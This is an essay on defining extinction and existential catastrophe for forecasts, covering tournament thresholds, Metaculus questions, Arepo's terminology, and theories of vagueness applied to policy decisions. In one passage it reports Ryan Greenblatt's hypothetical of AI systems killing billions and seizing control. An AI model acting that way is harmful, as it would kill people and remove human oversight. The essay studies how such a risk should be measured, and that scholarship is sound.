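Forecasters need exact wording because somebody must later decide who was right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Between June and October they made individual forecasts, then joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their numbers. Rose Hadshar explains that the organisers couldn't wait to check forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 before awarding prizes, so for those they rewarded participants who best predicted the other participants' answers.

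The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10 per cent of people died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 and 1 per cent. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to persuade one another. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because the forecasters last updated them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

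The thresholds worked as intended in one respect. When experts put the risk of extinction six times as high as superforecasters did, readers could be fairly sure that the two groups expected different futures and were not just using the word "extinction" differently.

But the choice of threshold also affects which danger looks most serious. Hadshar reports these medians for superforecasters, of which the figures for pathogens come from a survey held after the tournament:

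| Cause, by 2100 | More than 10% die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Non-human causes such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

Nuclear weapons are nearly twice as dangerous as artificial intelligence by the first threshold, and about a fifth as dangerous by the second. Both rankings are valid, but a foundation that saw only one column might spend its money very differently from one that saw only the other.

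Defining an event exactly doesn't guarantee a meaningful probability either. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the format would affect superforecasters and experts much less, since they are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks, but the tournament did not test this.

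### A committee of biologists

Counting people requires a rule for who is a person. Bridget Williams gives the definition of "humans" that the institute used when it asked for the year of human extinction and the number of future births. Biological creatures count as human if any one of these is true:

- They descend from the people of 2022 through an unbroken chain of live births.
- They could mate with the people of 2022 and produce viable offspring.
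- At least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors, picked at random from major universities in 2022, would identify them as *Homo*.

If humanity is defined by a chain of live births, generation 40,000 in the million-year case is still human, however much its members have changed, because every generation was born to the one before. This definition also helps explain the superforecasters' extinction forecasts, which had a median year of 15,000 but a 90 per cent range that ran to the year 1,640,000. Such a late date would be odd if slow evolution could end humanity first.

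One drawback is that descendants who took to the sea and came to look like seals would be human too. The definition also creates new borderline cases. It is unclear, for example, whether a child grown in an artificial womb has had a live birth. If it hasn't, and if its genes are too altered for it to have children with anyone from 2022, its status depends on the professors. If exactly half of all biology professors would call such people *Homo*, a random panel of 100 would reach the required 50 votes about 54 per cent of the time. If 45 per cent would, the panel would do so about 18 per cent of the time. Whether a whole population counted as human could therefore depend on which professors were picked. A larger panel would reduce the role of chance, but its members would still be voting on a question that may have no answer.

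### If everyone uploads

Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, are more recent. jzima (2017) posed the plainest version of the question in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, and by October 2025 about 1,800 forecasters had collectively put the chance at 1 per cent. The forecast was 2 per cent for will_aldred's (2024) *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. It was also 2 per cent for *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which has the same threshold as the tournament.

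So a fall in the population to below 5,000 caused by AI alone seemed twice as likely as extinction from any cause. Both forecasts can be right, because a few thousand people might survive, but only if at least half of the AI disasters on that scale leave survivors. More likely, the forecasts differ because different people answered the two questions. Only 76 people had answered the one about AI, and when 44 had, their median forecast was 1 per cent and their mean was 19 per cent.

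Suppose that in the 2080s everyone chooses to be uploaded to a computer, the last human body dies in 2095, and the uploaded people say they have never been happier. Under the definition in jzima's question, these people would not be human, because it includes only biological creatures who descend from the people of about 2000 through live births, or who could have children with them.

| Question | Forecast, October 2025 | Answer if everyone uploads |
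|---|---|---|
| Are humans extinct before 2100? | 1% | Yes, because uploads have no bodies |
| Are humans extinct five years after AGI? | 2% | Yes if "human" has the same meaning and the last body has died by then |
| Has AI reduced the population below 5,000 before 2100? | 2% | Unclear, since AI may have supplied the technology but people made the choice |
| Has the population fallen by at least 10% in five years before 2100? | 33% | Yes if uploads don't count and enough people move quickly |

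On Greaves and MacAskill's definition, by contrast, humanity would be flourishing in 2095, provided that uploads have at least comparable moral status. A forecast of extinction by the biological definition therefore includes some futures that many transhumanists hope for. Readers cannot work out the probability of a disaster from the forecast alone, because it doesn't specify how much of the 1 per cent consists of such futures.

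Much smaller differences in wording can matter too. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe requires 10 per cent of people to die, whereas Metaculus's requires the population to fall by 10 per cent. If a famine killed 12 per cent of people over five years while births and other deaths continued at today's rates, the population would fall by only about 8 per cent. The famine would count as a catastrophe in the tournament but not on Metaculus.

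### The dystopia that nobody could define

Ord's "existential catastrophe" is harder to test for than extinction, because it also covers futures in which people survive. A 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

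According to Josh Rosenberg of the institute, who comments online as Jhrosenberg, the team wanted to keep its definition close to Ord's. But after interviews with experts, they "struggled to get satisfying resolution criteria" for an unrecoverable dystopia and especially for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They settled on extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse would count as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, either the world economy stayed below 1 trillion dollars a year in 2022 prices or the population stayed below 1 million, continuously for at least a million years. The team's worried advisers thought this would cover enough of what concerned them.

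This definition is exact, but nobody will ever use it to decide whether a real collapse qualifies. Its cutoffs also give odd results. A world economy a hundredth the size of today's could stagnate for 999,000 years, and a single good harvest after that would mean the collapse did not qualify.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He thought that if AI systems seized control, the economy would probably grow enormously and the AIs would probably keep some humans alive. In one of his examples, AIs kill billions of people and take over, then give the survivors a billionth of all resources, which is enough to support a huge digital population. Neither the economy nor the population falls below the institute's thresholds. Someone who agreed with Greenblatt and put the total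 risk at 8 per cent would have to report 2 per cent under the definition.

Greenblatt suggested testing whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He would exclude AIs that people had deliberately chosen as successors and that turned out as intended. His test comes much closer to what people fear about a takeover, but "easily", "in control" and "as intended" all have borderline cases, and he regretted that the test had to be so complicated. He conceded that people might disagree about whether a peaceful takeover, in which AIs earn most of the world's wealth, would be so bad. Better wording can separate that disagreement from the question of how likely such a takeover is, but it cannot resolve the disagreement.

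### Why 5,001 survivors matter no less than 4,999

Setting the threshold for extinction at 5,000 people probably makes little difference to the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster sees a 1 per cent chance that nobody is left in 2100, a 0.05 per cent chance that between 1 and 4,999 people are left, and a 0.05 per cent chance that between 5,000 and 49,999 are. The probability of "extinction" is then 1 per cent with a threshold of one person, 1.05 per cent with 5,000 and 1.1 per cent with 50,000. Few of the disasters that people imagine would leave a number of survivors in that range, so analysts with different thresholds will publish almost the same probability. The choice of α, the share of value that an existential catastrophe must destroy, made more difference in the earlier example. The result was 2, 7 or 17 per cent, because a lot of probability lay between the competing thresholds. Forecasters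 can check how much their threshold matters by repeating the calculation with two or three others.

A threshold that is harmless in forecasting, such as 5,000 survivors, can still mislead people who use it to decide what to do. Two more survivors mean two more lives and a very slightly better chance of recovery, and this benefit is about the same whether the total is near 3,000, 5,000 or 7,000. After a nuclear winter, 5,001 people in one valley would be in practically the same danger as 4,999 and would have just as strong a claim to be rescued. Parfit, whom Arepo calls the godfather of modern longtermism, thought the great difference was between some survivors and none, which gives no special importance to the five-thousandth.

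A planner whose only goal was to prevent "extinction" in the tournament's sense would value raising the number of survivors in the worst case from 4,999 to 5,001, but not from 6,000 to 60,000. If Rodriguez is right that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, the second increase would do more to prevent actual extinction.

A count also leaves out whether the survivors can have children, how spread out they are, whether they are miserable, and what happens to them later. In the tournament's question about AI, a fall below 5,000 counted as extinction even if the population later grew back to billions. The genetic study that inferred a crash among our ancestors 900,000 years ago estimated that only about 1,280 of them were breeding. If the study is right, they may have been "extinct" by this standard for more than 100,000 years, although their descendants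 are alive today.

### Arepo's vocabulary for the long term

Arepo thinks longtermists should talk less about thresholds and more about expected value, and wants new terms for doing so. In the essay on biased terminology, Arepo objects that an "existential" catastrophe need not threaten anyone's existence. A civilisation that filled the galaxy and lasted until the end of the universe could still count as having suffered one if its people were less happy than they might have been. Arepo would separate the questions of how many people will live and how well they will live, which the term combines.

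"Unrecoverable" is also problematic. Hardly any collapse makes recovery strictly impossible, so in practice the word must mean that recovery is improbable. But the chance of reaching the stars may already be low, and on some assumptions we would already be in an "unrecoverable" state. Arepo also objects to "suffering catastrophe", usually defined as suffering on an astronomical scale. Someone who gave enough weight to suffering could apply the term to a universe of happy people who occasionally felt a little sad about their ancestors.

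Arepo proposes four criteria for better terms:

- The main concepts should have well-defined formal relationships to one another.
- Sharp categories should be reserved for things that differ in kind, such as plants and animals, and not for things that differ mainly in degree, such as mountains and hills.
- The language should be as close as possible to natural usage.
- The language should be precise and should not suggest anything that the definition leaves out.

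The last two often conflict, as Arepo admits. The rule about mountains and hills is the most useful against vagueness because it discourages people from drawing a line where nothing important changes. It would count against drawing one at α or at 5,000 survivors.

Arepo then builds a hierarchy on these principles, in which each term for a change for the worse has a counterpart for a change for the better.

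| Term | Meaning | Words that are still vague |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist regress | A noteworthy fall in the expected value of the long-term future | noteworthy |
| Contraction | An event that noticeably lowers the expected number of people | noticeably, people |
| Average wellbeing decrease | An event that noticeably lowers average wellbeing per person | noticeably, wellbeing |
| Milestone contraction, or milestone catastrophe | A contraction that puts us back behind an achievement that seems essential for reaching astronomical numbers of people | essential, astronomical |
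| Sub-milestone contraction | A contraction that sets back progress without undoing a milestone | progress |
| Premature extinction | All our sentient descendants die out long before the universe's heat death | sentient, descendants, long before |

In this terminology, what MacAskill calls the collapse of civilisation is a "preindustrial technological milestone contraction". The phrase is clumsy and has not caught on, but it specifies the level of technology to which the survivors have fallen. Under the usual vocabulary, a recession is not an existential catastrophe, so people may forget about it. Classing it as a sub-milestone contraction lets them ask how much expected value it removes.

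Arepo at first presented contraction and average wellbeing decrease as the two kinds of longtermist regress, so that every regress had to be one or the other. A commenter found a counterexample. Let N be the number of years that people will live in total, in some enormous unit, and let W be their average wellbeing per year. On the original path, N and W are both certain to be 3, so total value is 9. On the alternative path, a coin toss decides between two futures:

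| Result | N | W | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Tails | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 7 |

A switch to the alternative raises the expected population from 3 to 4 and expected average wellbeing from 3 to 4, yet expected total value falls from 9 to 7. It is a longtermist regress, but by Arepo's definitions it is an expansion and an increase in wellbeing. The general formula shows why:

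E(N × W) = E(N) × E(W) + Cov(N, W)

The covariance, Cov(N, W), is negative when large populations tend to have low wellbeing. Here it is −9, so the expected total is 4 × 4 − 9 = 7. Multiplying the two averages gives the expected total only when the covariance is zero.

Arepo accepted the point and now treats the two terms as rules of thumb, for use when one quantity stays roughly constant. Another possible fix is to define average wellbeing as expected total value divided by the expected number of life-years. The average then falls from 3 to 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75, so the switch counts as a decrease after all. Multiplying this average by the expected number of life-years always gives the exact expected total value, but the average is less intuitive because it gives more weight to futures with more people in them.

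This exchange shows why formal definitions are useful. Nobody could have found such a clear counterexample to "existential catastrophe", because its parts have no agreed mathematical relationship. Arepo's terms remove a lot of ambiguity, and they let people describe a loss by its size without deciding whether it is large enough to deserve a name. If we drop "noteworthy", the top term in the hierarchy needs no threshold.

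Whom to count is still an open question, though. Arepo says that "people" is shorthand for whatever beings generate value. A reader of the terminology essay objected that such language leads audiences to forget about other animals, much as "mankind" once led them to forget about women, and preferred "sentient beings". That term includes animals more clearly, but sentience may have borderline cases too. Another commenter thought the hierarchy assumed total utilitarianism. Arepo replied that someone with different values could replace "wellbeing" with "value". That change would make the scheme more neutral but less informative.

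### Carnap's explication, and whether it changes the subject

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described the general method behind all these proposals, which he called explication. It means replacing a loose concept with a more exact one that serves some purpose better. His example was "fish". People once used the word for more or less anything that lived and swam in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded whales, because the animals it covers have far more in common.

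Carnap gave four standards for a good replacement. It should be similar enough to the old concept that we can use it in most of the same cases, although he allowed considerable differences. It should have exact rules of use. It should be fruitful, which for a scientific concept means that it helps us state many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three standards permit. He thought we should ask whether a replacement is satisfactory, and that it made little sense to ask whether it is true.

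By these standards, defining extinction as a population below 5,000 does quite well. The definition is simple and fairly exact, and it was fruitful because it let 169 people compare their forecasts. It matches ordinary usage for most sudden disasters, but not when 4,000 people survive and the population recovers. Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe in terms of lost expected value is fruitful because it connects the term to decisions, but it isn't exact until someone specifies α and a set of probabilities.

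P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. Someone who wishes they understood the human heart does not want a physiology textbook. Similarly, a person who asks whether humanity will survive may be asking whether anything they love will last, and telling them that the population will stay above 5,000 does not answer that question. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocket knife, useful for many jobs, but that a scientist who needs very thin slices should use a special instrument.

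Both of them seem right about different cases. A conservation officer who wants to compare frogs with ferns needs a precise definition and loses little by using it. But when the Forecasting Research Institute replaced "destruction of humanity's longterm potential" with conditions on output and population, it left out three quarters of what Greenblatt had in mind. Strawson's complaint has some force there. The institute chose the conditions partly because it could write them down, and a reader who saw only the headline figure might think it answered Ord's question.

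Adding new measures may change the subject less than redefining existing terms. Critics of the IUCN Red List used to complain that a species could be classed as Least Concern after disappearing from most of its historic range. IUCN kept the category and added a separate measure, the Green Status of Species, which shows how far a species is from full recovery. A species can now be both Least Concern and "depleted". Forecasters could similarly publish separate probabilities that no biological humans remain, that no sentient descendants of any kind remain, and that one government rules everyone and has held no free election for a century. The last of these criteria would miss some tyrannies and include a few harmless regimes, and forecasters would have to define a free election.

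## Deciding when it is indeterminate what counts as a catastrophe

A government with separate forecasts of extinction and of replacement by successors still has to decide which to work harder to prevent. Suppose it can afford only one of two equally expensive policies. Policy A would cut the chance that everyone dies without successors from 3 to 2 per cent. Policy B would cut the chance that successors gradually replace us from 20 to 15 per cent.

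Let k be the share of the future's value that replacement would lose. If k is 0, our successors' future would be as good as ours, and if k is 1, replacement is as bad as extinction. Policy A saves 1 per cent of the future's value in expectation, or 1 point. Policy B saves 5k points. They are equal at k = 0.2, so A is better if k is lower and B is better if it is higher. (Shiller, who expects artificial successors to live better than we do, would make k negative and choose A without hesitation.)

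The size of k depends on what the successors are like and on how much those qualities matter. Suppose we knew everything scientists could tell us about the successors, including how many there would be, how their brains or circuits would work and how they would spend their days. If the successors are borderline cases of sentience, there may still be no fact about how large k is. Its size would then be indeterminate, which seems different from being unknown.

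### How theories of vagueness treat a borderline successor

Epistemicists deny that there is a difference. On their view, which Timothy Williamson defended in *Vagueness* (1994), every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. So the successors are either sentient or not, and in the million-year case some human mother has a child who is not human. As J. Robert G. Williams explains in *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williamson thinks we could never find such a boundary because its position depends on how a whole community uses the word. Small changes in usage would move the boundary, so a guess could be correct only by luck.

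Dougherty (2013) points out in *Vague Value* that epistemicism has odd results in ethics. If you have promised to meet someone at seven, epistemicism implies that there is an exact taxi fare, say $35.41, at which you no longer have to take the taxi to be on time, and that nobody could ever discover it. If one cent can separate right from wrong, perhaps the difference between them is less important than we thought. Likewise, if one altered gene can separate human successors from non-human ones, it is hard to believe that most of the future's value depends on which side of the line our successors fall.

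Supervaluationists usually say that a claim is true if it is true on every precisification (every acceptable way of making its vague terms precise), false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. On this view, "These successors are sentient" is neither true nor false. "There is a last human generation" is true, because there is one on every precisification, even though no particular generation is the last on all of them.

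Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. The claim that the successors are sentient might be true to degree 0.6. In the million-year case, each claim that a human mother has a human child is very nearly true, but the tiny shortfalls from full truth add up over thousands of generations.

These theories can lead to different decisions. Robert Williams gives the example of a bower bird that values an outcome by the number of blue things in it. The bird can make either one clearly blue object, which would add 1, or two borderline ones. If it is not true that the borderline objects are blue, they add nothing. If borderline claims are both true and false, as a few philosophers believe, the two objects add 2. If each is blue to degree 0.6, they add 1.2. So the bird should make the clearly blue object on the first theory and the borderline pair on the other two.

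The same reasoning applies to the two policies. Suppose that only the amount of sentient life matters and that our successors would be as numerous and, if sentient, as happy as we would have been. We could measure k by counting either the lives that are truly sentient or those that are truly not sentient and so truly lost.

| Status of "They are sentient" | k if we count sentient lives | k if we count lost lives |
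|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 1, so B is better | 0, so A is better |
| Both true and false | 0, so A is better | 1, so B is better |
| True to degree 0.6 | 0.4, so B is better | 0.4, so B is better |

Only the degree theorist gets the same answer both ways, which is a strong point in favour of degrees. But the choice of 0.6 needs to be justified. If 0.85 would be just as reasonable, k could be 0.15, which would make A better.

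### When a full description is enough

People who think vagueness is harmless can suggest that we simply stop using the vague word. We would describe each outcome in full and decide how good it is without asking whether it counts as extinction, collapse or catastrophe. Spencer (2022) formulates a strong version of this idea, on which it is not rational to prefer one possibility to another if they agree on every precise fact and differ only in how we answer a vague question.

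This works well when only the word is vague. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, remarks that someone who has examined a Kidd's Orange Red apple and measured the light it reflects will not keep wondering whether it is red. Likewise, a planner who knows how many people survived a war, how old they are and what they have to eat can decide how to help them without deciding whether civilisation has collapsed. Anyone who cares only about how our descendants think, feel and live also doesn't need to decide whether they are "human".

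It fails when we know everything about an outcome except how much it matters. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty compares a reddish-orange patch with a nineteen-week fetus. You have nothing left to worry about once you learn that the conventions for "red" don't settle whether the patch is red, but if you learn that the conventions for "permissible" don't settle whether you may destroy the fetus, you still have to decide what to do. More biological detail may not help. Dougherty imagines a zygote growing into a child in an incubator while we watch every cell divide through a microscope. At some stage we would save it rather than a cat, but it is hard to believe that we should start at a particular millisecond.

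A complete circuit diagram of a borderline sentient successor leaves us in the same position. Spencer suggests that the vague question may not matter even for pain. If so, a rational person would give a borderline pain one definite value, whether or not we call it pain. But different people could choose different values, and the government still needs to know whether k is above or below 0.2.

### Unknown k and indeterminate k

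Suppose first that k is unknown. The successors are either clearly sentient (k = 0) or clearly not (k = 1), and the government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they are not. The average value of k is 0.1, so B saves half a point on average and A is better because it saves 1. If research could reveal the answer before the government chose, the government would save 5 points in one case out of ten and 1 point in the other nine, or 1.4 on average. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.4 points to find out.

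If k is indeterminate between 0 and 1, research into its value is worth nothing, because k has no exact value to discover. A is better on precisifications that put k below 0.2, and B is better on those that put it above. Making A more effective would hardly help. To be better on every precisification, A would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 5 points, but the total risk is only 3 points.

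If k is indeterminate between 0.3 and 0.9, B saves between 1.5 and 4.5 points and is better on every precisification. The government should choose B even though there is no fact about how much better it is. An analyst who can show k is at least 0.3 doesn't need to settle what sentience or humanity is.

Epistemicists would treat the range from 0 to 1 as ordinary uncertainty about a number we can never know. If they spread their confidence evenly over the range, k averages 0.5 and B saves 2.5 points. Averaging makes sense when we are uncertain about the facts, but Robert Williams thinks that people should set aside uncertainty about what is valuable when they decide what to do. Our uncertainty about k could be of either kind, so even an epistemicist may not be justified in using the average.

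### Rules for choosing without an answer

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), Robert Williams develops his own account using an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, an imaginary machine called the Cabinet. A man called Alpha goes in and a man called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers to take 100 dollars from him and give Omega thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, and would otherwise spend the money on a farewell party.

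| | If Alpha is Omega | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Have the party | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50 per cent chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0 on average and the party −40, so he should invest. But when his survival is indeterminate, he has no chances with which to average the columns. Williams discusses several rules for such cases:

- **Caprice:** an option is permissible if it is best on at least one precisification. Alpha may invest or have the party.
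- **Randomize:** choose at random, giving each option a chance equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best.
- **Levi's rule**, which Isaac Levi designed for ordinary uncertainty: discard options that are best on no precisification, then choose the one with the best worst case.

All three rules favour B if k is indeterminate between 0.3 and 0.9. If k is indeterminate between 0 and 1, Caprice allows either policy. Under Randomize, if the precisifications are spread evenly, the government has a 20 per cent chance of choosing A and an 80 per cent chance of choosing B. Levi's rule favours B because its worst case is better. The worst case for both policies is k = 1, where the expected loss is 22 per cent of the future's value under A (2 + 20) and 18 per cent under B (3 + 15).

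Williams's account rules out compromise. In his example, a patient is borderline between life and death, and doctors can give the best treatment, which is expensive, a cheap but mediocre one, or none. If they were merely unsure whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best on one precisification and no treatment is best on the other, so Williams's rules forbid the cheap one.

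This is hard to accept as advice to a government. Suppose that sentience is all or nothing, so that it is indeterminate whether k is 0 or 1. Policy C costs the same and cuts the risk of extinction from 3 to 2.2 per cent and the risk of replacement from 20 to 16 per cent.

| Policy | Points saved if k = 0 | Points saved if k = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

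Policy C is almost as good as the best policy in each column, but Caprice forbids it because it isn't the best in either. A degree theorist who set k at 0.5 could choose C, and many officials would surely want to.

The rules also forbid the government from flipping a coin between A and B. If k is 0, a coin flip would save 0.5 points on average, less than the 1 point A would save. If k is 1, it would save 3 points on average, less than the 5 points B would save. Yet Randomize requires a random choice. Williams answers that someone who chooses at random makes up their mind, whereas someone who flips a coin tries to stay neutral. This distinction is harder to apply to a cabinet of ministers than to one person.

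Williams has a better argument for allowing either choice. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, he observes that anyone who condemned the government for choosing A would have to take a side on the indeterminate question, and that choice would be as arbitrary as the government's. He expects such decisions to feel uncomfortable, because the same process could easily have produced the opposite result. When there is a clearly acceptable option, we should take it. If you have promised the bower bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, you should bring the spoon. Similarly, if people are going to create successors anyway, they should create clearly sentient ones rather than borderline ones.

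### A series of acceptable choices

Permissive rules can be dangerous when one choice follows another. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal, enough for a mediocre party worth 5 instead of 10. Caprice allows him to invest, because he might be Omega, and then allows him to cancel, because he might not be. He ends with +5 or −95, which is worse in either case than the +10 or −90 he would have had if he had chosen the party at the start. A government that paid to switch from A to B and then paid to switch back would make the same mistake.

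The danger is greater if the series leads to something irreversible. Suppose people can alter their descendants in 100 steps, one per generation. Each step lets the descendants live on less food and leaves more land for wild animals, a benefit worth 0.5 per cent of our future's value. With no steps, our descendants are clearly sentient. After all 100, they clearly feel nothing and their future is worthless. Suppose there are 100 precisifications, each placing the loss of sentience at a different step.

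Each step is a disaster on one precisification and an improvement on the other 99, so Caprice allows every generation to take its step. If each generation follows Randomize without regard to past choices, it takes its step with a probability of 99 per cent, and the chance that people take all 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. They would then have lost everything in return for benefits worth half as much. That is worse on every precisification than never having started, so nobody would have chosen it as a plan.

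Robert Williams deals with this by having earlier choices constrain later ones. Each choice rules out the precisifications on which it was not best, and later choices must be best on at least one of those that remain. The first generation takes its step with a probability of 99/100, the second with 98/99, the third with 97/98 and so on. The chance of getting through 90 steps is 10 per cent. Nobody takes the last step, because after 99 steps the only precisification left is the one on which the hundredth is the disaster. The same probabilities appear in his model of a person classifying a row of colour patches that runs from red to orange, where they explain why someone who has just called one patch red feels strong pressure to call the next one red too.

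Someone who averaged would refuse even the first step. An epistemicist would see a 1 per cent chance of losing everything in exchange for a 0.5 per cent benefit, and a degree theorist could see a certain loss of 1 per cent of our descendants' sentience. So the theories lead to different advice at the start of the series, long before any clearly borderline case.

Holding later choices to earlier judgements is also difficult when different people make the choices. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* argues against Williams that no basic rule of rationality links choices made at different times. Even if one person should stick to their own arbitrary judgement, it is less clear why people should be bound by one their great-grandparents made. The first generation could instead consider the whole series and set a limit, perhaps at step 10, in a treaty or constitution. Step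 11 would not be special, but a sharp limit can be worth having if people would otherwise gradually pass every possible stopping point.

Governments may also want to postpone a choice, and the philosopher Adam Elga found that Williams's rules can forbid this even when it is profitable. Suppose the broker pays Alpha a small sum, worth 1, to wait five minutes before deciding. If Alpha knows that he will then choose at random with even odds, waiting is worth +56 if he is Omega and −94 if he is not. Investing now is better in the first case and having the party now is better in the second, so waiting is best in neither. This seems wrong, since he could make either choice later and keep the extra money. Williams suggests that Alpha should assume he will choose rationally, which means investing if he is Omega and having the party if he is not. Waiting is then best in both cases.

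### Broome on values that are hard to compare

Even when we know who will be sentient, k may be indeterminate because extinction and replacement threaten different things. Replacement might preserve happiness but lose our languages, religions and family ties. To find k, we would have to decide how much happiness matters compared with these.

John Broome argued in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that such comparisons are vague. Suppose you can give a bag of goods to an arts charity or a homelessness charity. On Broome's view, it is indeterminate which choice is better, because nothing settles how much art is worth a night's shelter. Ruth Chang thinks instead that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

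Both views explain why a small improvement leaves the choice as hard as before. An extra penny for one charity would break a tie, but it does not settle this choice. Similarly, if policy A saved 1.1 points instead of 1, the ranking would flip at k = 0.22 instead of 0.2, which is still well inside a range from 0 to 1.

Broome relied on what he called the collapsing principle: if it is false that A is better than B, and not false that B is better than A, then B is better than A. Suppose there were cases in which neither option was better and the two were not equal. If the edge of that range were vague, there would be cases there in which it was false that A was better and indeterminate whether B was. The principle implies that B is better in those cases, so the edge would have to be sharp. Since a sharp edge is implausible, Broome concluded that such comparisons are vague throughout the range.

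Few of Broome's critics accept the collapsing principle. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that it leads to a contradiction if there are any borderline cases. But Elson also defends Broome's conclusion without the principle, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incomparable values and offers a model that includes both. Dougherty gives an example of how they could combine. Perhaps Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. A series of ever less creative Michelangelos would eventually include one who is clearly less creative than Mozart, but there is no exact point at which the comparison becomes possible.

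The dispute makes little difference to the government, which may choose either policy whichever view is right. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Robert Williams argues that the features Chang finds in conflicts between values also appear when something is indeterminate and no values conflict. If so, how hard the choice feels doesn't show which view is right.

### Is the vagueness in our words or in morality itself?

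If k were indeterminate only because people had not settled what "valuable" means, perhaps they could determine k by studying how they use the word. Schoenfield thinks this would be a strange way to answer a moral question. In one of her cases, Cheryl and her partner agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them data on how their community uses "permissible". They study it through the night, find that every meaning consistent with the data allows the abortion, and are relieved.

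Such data might help someone who wondered whether a man was bald, but Schoenfield denies that Cheryl could use it to work out what to do. She is addressing robust moral realists, who think that moral truths hold independently of how anyone thinks or talks. She argues that realists cannot explain moral vagueness by the looseness of language or by our ignorance of a sharp line, so they must accept that the moral facts themselves are vague. People who find it hard to believe that facts can be vague could treat this as an argument against realism.

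Sud (2019) replies in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* that realists can still locate the vagueness in language. On his account, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most reasonable to blame people who do wrong things. Two precise properties might differ only on whether we may amputate a bystander's arm to save five lives. It may be equally reasonable to blame people on the basis of either, so nothing settles which one "wrong" refers to. A community that applied the word a little more freely would still use it to blame people, so the same two properties would remain candidates. The vagueness is then in the word, but no survey of usage could remove it. Sud notes that "conscious" and "person" raise the same problem.

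Other philosophers defend the options that Schoenfield rejects. Wen offers realists an account on which the reference of moral words shifts with usage, and *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* answers recent objections to the idea that the line is sharp but unknowable.

A vote among biology professors can settle whether a forecast of human extinction has come true, but it can't settle how bad our replacement would be if either Schoenfield or Sud is right. If Schoenfield is right, k could stay indeterminate even in a perfect language. If Sud is right, a perfect language might replace "valuable" with several precise words, each giving k a definite size, but we would have no reason to prefer one to the others, so the government would have much the same problem either way.

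### Parfit's spectrum, and what identity carries

Sometimes k seems indeterminate because we are asking whether the successors would still be us. Parfit gave a reason to ask something else. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagined a spectrum of possible operations. In the first, surgeons replace a few of his cells and he wakes up almost unchanged. Further along the spectrum, they replace more cells, making him more like the actress Greta Garbo. In the last, nothing of Parfit remains, and the person who wakes up is a replica of Garbo at thirty.

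Parfit clearly survives the first operation and clearly does not survive the last. For the operations in between, he thought the question "Will it be me?" has no answer, just as with the club that stopped meeting. He concluded that what matters in survival is the things that usually come with identity, such as memories, intentions and character, rather than identity itself. These things can continue to a greater or lesser degree.

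Robert Williams assumes for the sake of argument that identity matters, so Alpha has no basis for averaging. On Parfit's view, Alpha's concern for Omega could depend on how much of Alpha's mind Omega inherits, so Alpha can decide whether to invest without knowing whether he will survive. The money is worth 100 to Omega and the party is worth 10 to Alpha, so Alpha should invest if he cares about Omega more than a tenth as much as he cares about himself.

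We can treat humanity in the same way. Suppose our successors would be as happy as we would have been but would keep only a fifth of our culture, and let w be the share of the future's value that depends on that culture. Then k is 0.8w, and B is the better policy if w is above 0.25. The government no longer has to ask whether the successors are human. If w is indeterminate between 0.3 and 0.5, B is better on every precisification. If w is indeterminate between 0.1 and 0.5, the ranking is still indeterminate, but now because it is indeterminate how much culture matters.

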